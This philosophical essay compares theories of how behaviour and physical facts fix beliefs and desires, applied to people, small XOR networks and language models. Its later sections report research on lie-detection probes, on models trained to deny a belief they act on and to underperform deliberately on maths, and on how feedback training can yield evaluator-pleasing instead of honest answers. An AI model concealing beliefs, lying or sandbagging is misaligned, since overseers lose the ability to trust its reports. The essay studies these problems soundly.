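Economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that they know how a person plans, apart from some random variation. Even then, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many reward functions produce the same behaviour. If r is one of them, so is

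r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s)

Here s is the present situation, a the act, and s′ a situation that may follow, with probability p(s′|s, a). The number β, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and h can be any function of the situation. In effect, Karl gets h as extra reward when he acts to bring a situation about, and loses it again when he leaves.

Suppose that Karl walks to a café every morning and drinks a coffee. Perhaps the coffee is worth 10 to him and the walk is worth nothing. Or perhaps setting out is worth 10, the coffee is worth nothing, and leaving the café without one is worth −10. If we ignore the small effect of β, both accounts predict the same behaviour. But if someone closes the road, Karl still has a reason to set out only on the second account.

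Rawat and Rust survey several ways to choose between such accounts:

| What investigators assume or arrange | What they can then work out |
|---|---|
| they know what the person wants | the person's beliefs |
| the person's beliefs match the real probabilities | the rewards, if they also know the value of one act in every situation |
| they watch the person in two sufficiently different environments | the rewards, except for a constant added to all of them |

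One study of the first kind looked at professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. The researchers counted a win as 1 and anything else as 0. With some restrictions on the servers' possible beliefs, they could then infer what the servers believed about the effects of serving in different directions. The assumption in the second row is a strict form of charity. It would settle the umbrella case, but only by ruling out that Karl is wrong about the weather. If the value assumed for the known act is wrong, the model can fit all of Karl's behaviour perfectly and still get his preferences wrong.

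Investigators can rely on some predictions about what a person would do in new conditions without knowing which reward function is correct, because every reward function that fits the evidence leads to those same predictions.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the usual models of how people choose, and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred rewards become wrong. These results are advances, but they don't overturn the theorem about unknown planners. Watching Karl on days when the road is open and days when it is closed will separate a taste for coffee from a taste for setting out if he plans sensibly, but not if his way of planning could be anything at all.

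### Must there be one answer?

Lewis admitted some indeterminacy from the start. He thought the meanings of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their parts, so "gavagai" might have several good translations. He also thought sometimes no interpretation fits all six principles and several compromises are equally good. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could fit every principle perfectly and still ascribe different beliefs or desires. If someone proved that the known principles allow this, he wrote, it would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and it is a weak argument because no example could count against it. It is better as advice, since the umbrella example does seem to show that rationalization alone leaves something out, and charity is a sensible addition.

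In the 1980s, replying to an argument of Putnam's, Lewis proposed another constraint, that words refer to the more natural of the candidates that fit their use. A candidate is natural in his sense if the things it covers really belong together, as pieces of gold do. "Green" then means green rather than "green until next year and blue afterwards", although both fit everything anyone has said so far, and "rabbit" means rabbit rather than "undetached rabbit part". This doesn't obviously help with the umbrella, because a credence of 0.5 is no more natural than one of 0.25. By 1983 Lewis had also conceded that if several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes conflict.

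Daniel Dennett expected such ties. We can predict a pot on a stove from physics and an alarm clock from what its makers designed it to do. We can usually predict a person or a good chess computer better by treating them as rational, ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and asking what they ought to do next. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. In his view, to have beliefs just is to behave in ways we can usefully predict from this stance. The patterns in the behaviour are real, and someone who ignored them would miss something. But two sets of beliefs and desires may describe the same pattern equally well, and then there is no further fact about which is correct.

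On this view, Karl-50 and Karl-25 are two descriptions of one man. The comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit fits well, since a simple rule converts one column of the table into the other. But it is hard to accept, because evidence about Karl's past or his brain could favour one column, while no evidence could favour Celsius over Fahrenheit. Dennett can reply that such evidence matters only if it helps to predict what Karl will do. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that behaviour is the only thing an interpretation can get right or wrong.

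### "But I know what I mean"

John Searle rejected that assumption. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), he argued that when he says "rabbit" he knows he means a rabbit and not an undetached part of one, so there must be a fact about what he means. If assuming that only behaviour matters leads to the conclusion that there is no such fact, he thought we should give up the assumption.

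Quine agreed that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism but denied that this refutes behaviourism. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains why appealing to what a speaker privately has in mind would not have persuaded him. For Quine, saying that Smith's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits only means that a translation which fits Smith's behaviour pairs it with our word "rabbit". He accepted that the same holds for one's own words. According to Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority*, the philosopher Simon Blackburn thought Quine should confine indeterminacy to translation between speakers, so that people could still know what they themselves mean.

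I think Searle is right that the conclusion is harder to believe than the behaviourism behind it. The conclusion is especially implausible when applied to beliefs. Karl-25 may not know whether his credence in rain is 0.25 or 0.3, but he surely knows that he doesn't think rain is as likely as not. Knowing this need not involve the kind of inward naming that Wittgenstein attacked, because Karl can describe his expectation in ordinary public words.

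But Searle's argument helps only with whether there is a fact about what he means, not with how other people could identify it. If he tells the translator "I mean the whole rabbit", she has to translate that sentence too, and a determined follower of Quine will find a translation in which it is about rabbit parts. Searle's knowledge of what he means also doesn't explain what makes it true that he means it, which was Lewis's question.

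### Rain on Twin Earth

Putnam's story of Oscar and his double, whose "water" is XYZ, raises the separate problem of how much of the world the physical record must include. Lewis's record includes the chemicals Karl absorbs as well as the facts about his brain, so it would show which liquid he had been drinking. A fuller account of his surroundings would show which liquid filled the lakes.

In his postscripts, Lewis nevertheless says that the beliefs he wants to ascribe to Karl are "in the head". In an example he takes from Saul Kripke, Pierre has heard of a city called "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. The city is London, so we can truly say that Pierre believes London is pretty. If he had been the same psychologically but people had used "Londres" for Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. Lewis thinks the same belief guides Pierre's behaviour in both cases, namely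 that the city he has heard of under that name is pretty. Which city that is depends on facts outside him. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, considers this the most explicit and best developed internalist strategy he knows of.

Putnam could reply that the phrase "the city he has heard of under that name" also needs something to give it meaning, and that Pierre's dealings with cities and names help do this. Lewis can partly accept this, since his principle of charity already refers to a person's history of evidence. They disagree about whether a mental state, considered apart from its surroundings, is still a belief with a definite content or only a state that would have such a content in the right surroundings.

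Neither answer distinguishes the two Karls, because the same rain falls on both. If Karl-25 had grown up on Twin Earth, where rain is XYZ instead of water, Putnam would say that his belief was about a different liquid, but Karl-25 would still have to decide how likely that liquid was to fall.

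## A small network that computes XOR, with every state visible

Nobody will ever have Karl's complete physical record, but researchers can have one for an artificial neural network. If the network is small enough, they can also list the possible explanations of how it works and test each one. XOR, or "exclusive or", is a convenient task for this. It is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. A staircase lamp with two switches often works this way, and is on when exactly one switch is up.

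There is more than one way to work out XOR:

- the "not both" algorithm: a or b, but not both
- the "without" algorithm: a without b, or b without a

The two algorithms give the same answer for every input, so a network's outputs cannot show which one it uses. Their intermediate steps differ, but the network's activations may not reveal the algorithm either. For example, a network could have two neurons, p and q, that each hold a single number, and an output neuron that adds the two numbers and gives "true" if the total is more than 2.

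| a, b | p | q | Output | p ≥ 1: "a or b" | q ≥ 1: "not both" | p = 2: "a without b" | q = 2: "b without a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | false | no | yes | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | true | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | true | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | false | yes | no | no | no |

We can read the same activations in two ways. If we count any activation of 1 or more as "yes", p computes "a or b", q computes "not both", and the output is true when both are "yes". If we count only 2 as "yes", p computes "a without b", q computes "b without a", and the output is true when either is "yes".

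### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly. Researchers usually explain networks in one of two ways. Some look for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, and then interpret it. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for it. Méloux and colleagues asked two questions about each method:

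1. Is there only one circuit that computes XOR?
2. Does a given circuit have only one reading?
3. Does only one algorithm match the network's internal states?
4. Does a given algorithm match them in only one place?

The answer was no every time. They ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 got every answer right. They then tried to read each of these 85 as a set of logic gates (simple operations such as "and" and "or") by testing the different ways of dividing each neuron's activations into true and false. Each circuit had 535.8 readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

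A search that started from just two candidate algorithms found 159 "perfect minimal mappings", including some for each algorithm. A mapping specifies which neurons carry out which steps and which activations count as true. It is perfect if it passes a causal test on every input, and minimal if it is not just a narrower version of another mapping.

In a second network of the same size, one circuit can be read in 24 ways. In 12 of them, one neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither"; in the other 12, they swap roles. The first neuron's role depends only on whether we set the threshold between true and false at −0.003 or 0.321.

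Larger networks have many more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. If anything, these figures are too low, because the search left out the circuits that use most of the network. The numbers fell when a network of fixed size had to learn several gates at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond the fourth did not noticeably reduce them further.

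### Swapping activations

The causal test is called an interchange intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of the neuron that supposedly carries out a certain step.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace that neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Do the same with the algorithm, replacing the result of that step for the base with its result for the source.
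4. Compare the two outputs.

We can try this on p with base 0, 0 and source 0, 1. The swap raises p from 0 to 1 and leaves q at 1, so the total is 2 and the output is false. The "without" algorithm correctly predicts this, but the "not both" algorithm predicts true, because "a or b" now holds and "not both" still does.

If we swap the base and source, p is 0 and q is 2, so the output is again false. This time the "without" algorithm wrongly predicts true, because "b without a" still holds. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the "without" algorithm is right 14 times and the "not both" algorithm 12 times. So neither algorithm describes exactly what these two neurons do, even though both fitted the table perfectly.

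The test is therefore much stricter than comparing activations with a table, but all 159 mappings got a perfect score. Two algorithms can both pass in one network if they match different neurons, or if their steps are so similar that no swap can tell them apart.

The second network suggests that the surplus is less dramatic than the numbers imply. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on it, and only four passed. None of the four contains "a without b", so the test ruled out the "without" algorithm for this network. One is the "not both" algorithm. Another is "not (both or neither)", which amounts to the same thing with true and false exchanged at the same neurons. The remaining two add redundant steps. A sceptic could fairly say that all four are versions of one algorithm. But its location is still not unique, because either of two neurons could be the one that computes "a or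 b".

### Larger networks

Méloux and colleagues accept that such tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models. They also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so the whole network has either no working circuit of this kind or at least 3,209.

Work from 2026 suggests that some non-uniqueness remains in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The alternatives sometimes differ in mechanism,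 since those in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable.

The narrower question of which smallest set of components carries the relevant information can have a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this set in 30 networks trained to compute whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far is odd, a task that extends XOR to many inputs. All 30 were always right, but the smallest set contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In five language models that differed only in their random starting point, however, exactly one pair of attention heads (components that pass information between words) was enough for a certain task. Networks that behave alike can therefore work differently, but a search within one of them may still find a single smallest circuit.

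### Any algorithm in any network

Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers look beyond single neurons. They redescribe a layer's activations with a reversible function, swap part of the new description, and convert the result back into activations. The question is how complicated this function should be allowed to be.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that:

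- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can
- no two inputs put a layer into the same state
- each layer has some state that leads to any given output
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm

The neurons p and q show why this works. Each of the four inputs gives a different pair of activations, so we can redescribe the pair as two labels that each identify the input. A swap replaces one label. Of the 16 combinations of labels, the four in which the labels agree must translate back into the original activations, but we can translate the other 12 into any activations we like. We choose activations that add up to more than 2 for the combinations where the algorithm predicts "true", and activations that add up to 2 or less for the rest. Both algorithms now pass every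 test, but we learn nothing about the network from this because we put the algorithm's answers into the translation ourselves.

The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that cannot perform the task. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then chooses Juana. With a complex enough translation, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, whose weights were random. Simple translations, which only rotated or reflected the activations, came close to a perfect match only after full training.

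One of these translations failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not been trained on. On another task, they could not match one of the algorithms much better than chance, probably because their translation was not complex enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples.

Other methods have a similar problem with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation of a network against explicit alternatives.

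### Should the mapping be simple?

The obvious response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations, although this misses information that some small networks store in more complicated ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that later parts of a network can easily use information that is available in a simple form. Neuroscientists defend linear decoders with the same reasoning. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) is stricter still and fixes the translation in advance, so that nobody can train it to produce the desired result.

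Simplicity does not guarantee a correct explanation either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one, and the model might do so too. If it does, replacing its "carry" state with the corresponding state from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. A simple linear translation, slightly more flexible than a rotation, made such swaps work.

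However, the translation had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other pushed the answer up or down by ten. When the researchers deleted both directions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the model evidently did not need this "carry" state to add.

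In the same way, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although gender doesn't affect verb number in English. A swap can therefore have the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use that connection.

### Does it matter if there are several?

Accepting every explanation that makes good predictions works well when the explanations differ in their level of detail. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists can describe a nerve cell as firing or describe the channels in its membrane, depending on what they want to explain, and the two descriptions do not compete. This approach works less well for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

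Geiger and colleagues have a better version of this reply. They compare the theorem with older arguments by Putnam and Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, but deny that each of these algorithms explains what it does. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. A translation built around the old examples gives us no way to predict how she will do with arrows, just as the one trained on some names failed on others.

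This gives researchers a practical reason to prefer some algorithms over others, at least for tasks with an open-ended range of inputs. XOR has only four inputs, so the "not both" and "without" algorithms can lead to different predictions only about what happens when someone interferes with the network or trains it further.

Some of the surplus may also be one explanation written in several ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two readings are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this by comparing the internal states of many networks. In one test, they wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, then made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. On a scale from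 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

This is a sensible way to merge "both or neither" with its mirror image without merging sorting and counting. But it works only if we have already limited which mappings are allowed. Without a limit, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that any suitable network that computes XOR implements both the sorting and counting algorithms, so the two would count as equivalent.

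### What a and b stand for

Even if researchers agree that a network uses the "not both" algorithm and agree on which neurons carry out each step, they still do not know what the neurons represent. The network might control the lamp on the staircase or check that a voter has ticked exactly one of two boxes, and every activation could be the same in both cases. Williams and colleagues therefore separate the question of which states are vehicles from the question of what gives them their content.

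Even calling the network an XOR network involves choosing which states count as true and which as false. Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that an "or" gate becomes an "and" gate if we swap the two. If we swap them throughout an XOR network, its output is true exactly when the two inputs are the same.

Geiger and colleagues give content to intermediate steps. On their account, a state represents that two faces have the same expression if it depends on whether they do and the system uses it accordingly. But they assume that the inputs represent faces and set aside how they come to do so. In the XOR network, whether a stands for a switch or a tick on a ballot depends on what the network is connected to. Its activations don't show this, so even a complete record of its internal states leaves more than one interpretation open, as with Karl's beliefs and desires.

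## Tests of whether language models have beliefs and desires

Lewis asked how the physical facts about Karl settle what he believes and desires. Chalmers similarly asks what propositional attitudes an artificial system has, given the computational facts about it. For a neural network, those facts include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and Chalmers adds any relevant facts about its surroundings.

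Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a program that would take in these facts and keep a running list of the system's attitudes. For a system playing chess, part of the log might read:

- goal: to win this game
- judgement, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win
- goal: to move the queen to f8
- action: the move itself

No log could record all of a system's attitudes. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or pigs can fly, along with endless other claims of the same form. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or letting researchers search for the ones that matter to them.

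A list of active concepts would not show how the concepts fit together, or whether the system believes, wants or merely supposes the proposition they form. For example, if a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, a detector may find two names and two countries without finding who lives where. Chalmers describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who found that when a language model connects a name with a country, the activation vectors for the name and the country share values in a special part of the activation space. A probe that detects these shared values can output the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

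Some philosophers will object that a computer program has no mind and therefore no beliefs to log. Chalmers lets these sceptics take part in the project by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70, although hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. But if generalized attitudes count, even a perfect log might not show that a system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

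### Probes for truth

A language model converts each word of a text into a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers before it predicts the next word. Researchers can test whether these activations distinguish true statements from false ones by training a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, much as Kamitani and Tong's decoder did with voxel responses. They adjust the weights on statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", until the sum is positive for the true ones and negative for the false ones. Then they test the probe on new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if statements further along it are more often true.

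In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy for probes of this general kind. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recount finding that none of the statements used as evidence contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlates with truth in statements without negation, but not in general.

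Later work has made the difficulty with negation look less like a general limit on probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that it also depends on the layer. A probe trained on statements without negation was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. It got nearly all negated statements backwards in layers 4 to 10 but worked well on them in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers link "Paris" with "capital of France" before the model has processed "not".

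### When the model says the opposite

If a probe could detect what a model believes, it should also detect when the model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested several lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. They first instructed 31 models to lie in answer to trivia questions that the models otherwise got right. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

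They then trained models to conceal something. One learned to assume that every user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée". But when asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it said it had no information about this.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to conceal |
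|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie in the last message?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The table gives median scores. The low scores are partly due to where the researchers set the cut-off, since both probes still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the concealing models. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage.

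Even a better probe would be hard to test, because researchers must first know whether a model is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the words as a reflex. Any method for telling these cases apart is itself a way of detecting lies, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that they can already recognise in some other setting. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Detectors that failed on those models may have failed because the models were not lying.

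Their own models did better on tasks outside their training. The two sets of models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60 and 78 per cent of cases on average, in tasks such as translation that never asked about it directly. This is much better evidence than a repeated denial, but it still depends on assuming that a state which affects such varied tasks is a belief.

### Four conditions for a belief

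Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers call it belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

| Condition | A state that passes | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it is mostly right where the model should know the facts | marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | gives true and false statements similar values |
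| Coherence: its values fit together and survive rewording | gives "Paris is in France, and Toronto is in Canada" the same value with the halves reversed | marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity: one way of reading it works across subjects | can be read in the same way for cities and for plants | can be read for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
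| Use: the model relies on it to produce its output | when researchers change "umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model recommends a newspaper for the rain | when they make the same change, the model's advice stays the same |

Requiring a probe to be accurate resembles the principle of charity, because it assumes that the model is right about simple matters. Accuracy is not enough, because researchers can only use statements whose truth is settled. Most of these are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so an accurate probe might be detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

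Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. However, a model may also keep track of an imaginary person's beliefs, which could be just as coherent, so coherent probabilities may not reflect the model's own beliefs.

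Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track the truth about numbers in one way and about cities in another, and they accept that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense. Failing to represent truth uniformly is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing to use the representation.

The condition that a system must use a representation best separates beliefs from by-products that only a probe can read. It is also the hardest condition to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on what it wants. An honest model can use true beliefs to inform people, and a dishonest one can use the same beliefs to deceive them. As with Karl and his umbrella, an investigator has to assume something about the system's desires to infer its beliefs from its actions.

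### Patients, werewolves and bets

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave the activations aside and ask whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict what a model will say and choose. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and blood pressure history
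- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given what another player has seen and heard
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

For every case, they gave each model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number between 0 and 1, as one of five ranges, and on a scale such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was simply whether to screen the patient, for example, or vote against the player. The remaining 12 expressed four different thresholds in three ways each. For a threshold of 20 per cent, the kidney prompts were in effect:

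- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent
- decide whether to screen, if missing the disease is four times as costly as screening a healthy person
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not

These should all lead to the same choice. If p is the probability of disease, the bet has a positive expected value when 4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/5. Comparing the costs gives the same result.

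Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with one hidden number z for each case. It assumes that the probability of a "yes" depends on z as follows:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number β must be positive, so a higher z makes "yes" more likely. With a large β, the choice switches sharply from "no" to "yes" at a value of z that depends partly on α.

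They estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. For new cases, they worked out z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

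For the best models, Smolin and Wilder got over 90 per cent as much above-chance predictive power from the single numerical answer as from all the other answers together. The strongest models also came close to using the thresholds in their instructions, however the prompt expressed them. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The statistical model's predictions for the strongest models remained accurate even for a type of prompt and an area it had not been fitted to.

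This is good evidence that the answers have a common source. It is less clear that z measures the strength of a belief on the right scale, because the decisions alone would fit equally well if we stretched or shifted the log-odds of z and adjusted α and β to compensate. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that a model's numerical answer equals z on average. This assumption is reasonable, like taking Karl at his word when he reports his credence, but the decisions don't establish it.

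The prompts also asked the models to reason before answering, so a model could write down an estimate and then apply the rule it had been given. To see how much the reasoning mattered, Smolin and Wilder had two models produce five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then sampled five probability answers from each line. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Some of what looks like the model's belief may therefore be specific to a particular conversation.

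Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such a state should be called a "belief", and whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so they also leave open whether beliefs would predict behaviour as well in longer tasks.

### What feedback cannot guarantee

Developers would like models to report their beliefs even about things nobody can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. An honest answer can therefore be false, as when a football referee relies on a mistaken linesman and wrongly calls a player offside.

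Suppose developers train a system to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and reward it when it agrees with a human engineer, whose verdicts during training are all right. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward. They give different answers only later, when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

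The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that:

- the system receives a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess
- the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations
- the training method has no preference among systems that do as well as possible during training

Under these conditions, training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of a system that answers honestly. A training method that meets the third condition and relies only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. Another theorem applies when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Under some technical assumptions, every system that does as well as possible will then learn to say what the evaluator would say.

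The main theorem shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. Real training methods might favour honest systems, for example if honesty were easier to learn, or they might favour dishonest ones. The same ambiguity affects Smolin and Wilder's results, since a model estimating what a competent doctor would conclude could show the same pattern as one estimating whether the patient was ill.

The theorem does not rule out training methods that examine a system's internal activations. Two systems that behave identically in training may still differ in their activations, for instance if only one represents the engineer's likely mistakes. A training method that detected this difference could favour the honest system, so it would not meet the third condition. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use feedback from inside the system.

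But training a probe on the engineer's verdicts would bring back the original problem. In its training examples, "correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" always coincide, so the probe could learn to detect either. Researchers would need further evidence, such as what happens inside the system when it examines a bug that they know about but the engineer would miss.

### Does a model want anything?

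Smolin and Wilder's prompts stated the costs or the points at stake. Their results therefore show how well models act on goals that someone gives them, not whether the models have goals of their own. Probes are also harder to apply to goals than to beliefs. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know which statements are true, but, as Chalmers points out, they have no comparable independent information about what a model wants.

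Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in the prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, which makes it hard to see that behaviour as serving one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different behaviour.

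The suggestion about separate agents fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs vary with the line of reasoning. Explaining a model's answers by a desire to please the user is riskier, because almost any helpful answer could count as evidence for that desire. The explanation is testable only if it predicts behaviour that other goals wouldn't produce, such as praising a bad poem when the instructions ask for frank criticism but the user obviously hopes for praise.

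A system with a stable goal should try other means when one fails, and should keep the goal when the wording changes in irrelevant ways. If the goal belongs to the model and not to its instructions, it should also remain when researchers remove the instructions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses an example from Smallville, a simulated town, that does well on planning but depends on instructions. The town's inhabitants are language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files of memories, plans and goals. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent talked to every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do, and included their suggestions in its plans.

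Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these conversations would be very hard to explain unless the agent had the goal of holding a party. That seems right, but the goal came from a sentence in a file. If someone had replaced that sentence with one about a chess tournament, the same language model would presumably have planned a tournament. The agent could still have had the goal, since people also adopt goals because someone asks them to. But the example suggests that the goal belonged to the whole agent, including its files, and not to the language model.

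Cooney and colleagues trained one type of model to do badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language, and then tested it without telling it to underperform. On new questions, including interview puzzles that disguised the mathematics in words, these models reasoned about underperforming 94 per cent of the time on average. The tendency was therefore stable and did not come from the prompt. But someone who wanted to hide her mathematical ability would normally hide it in French too, so the behaviour looks more like following a learned rule than pursuing a goal.

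The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a similar case, in which a man is disposed to turn on any radio that is off. Some philosophers distinguish such a disposition from being attracted to something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. By that standard, the party planner was attracted to inviting guests.

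A system's goal can remain uncertain even when its behaviour is stable. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, a system may acquire the unintended one and pursue it competently elsewhere. To tell the goals apart, researchers need to create a situation in which they lead to different actions, as in the example of closing the road to Karl's café. Researchers can only distinguish between goals they have thought of.

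### Different theories, different verdicts

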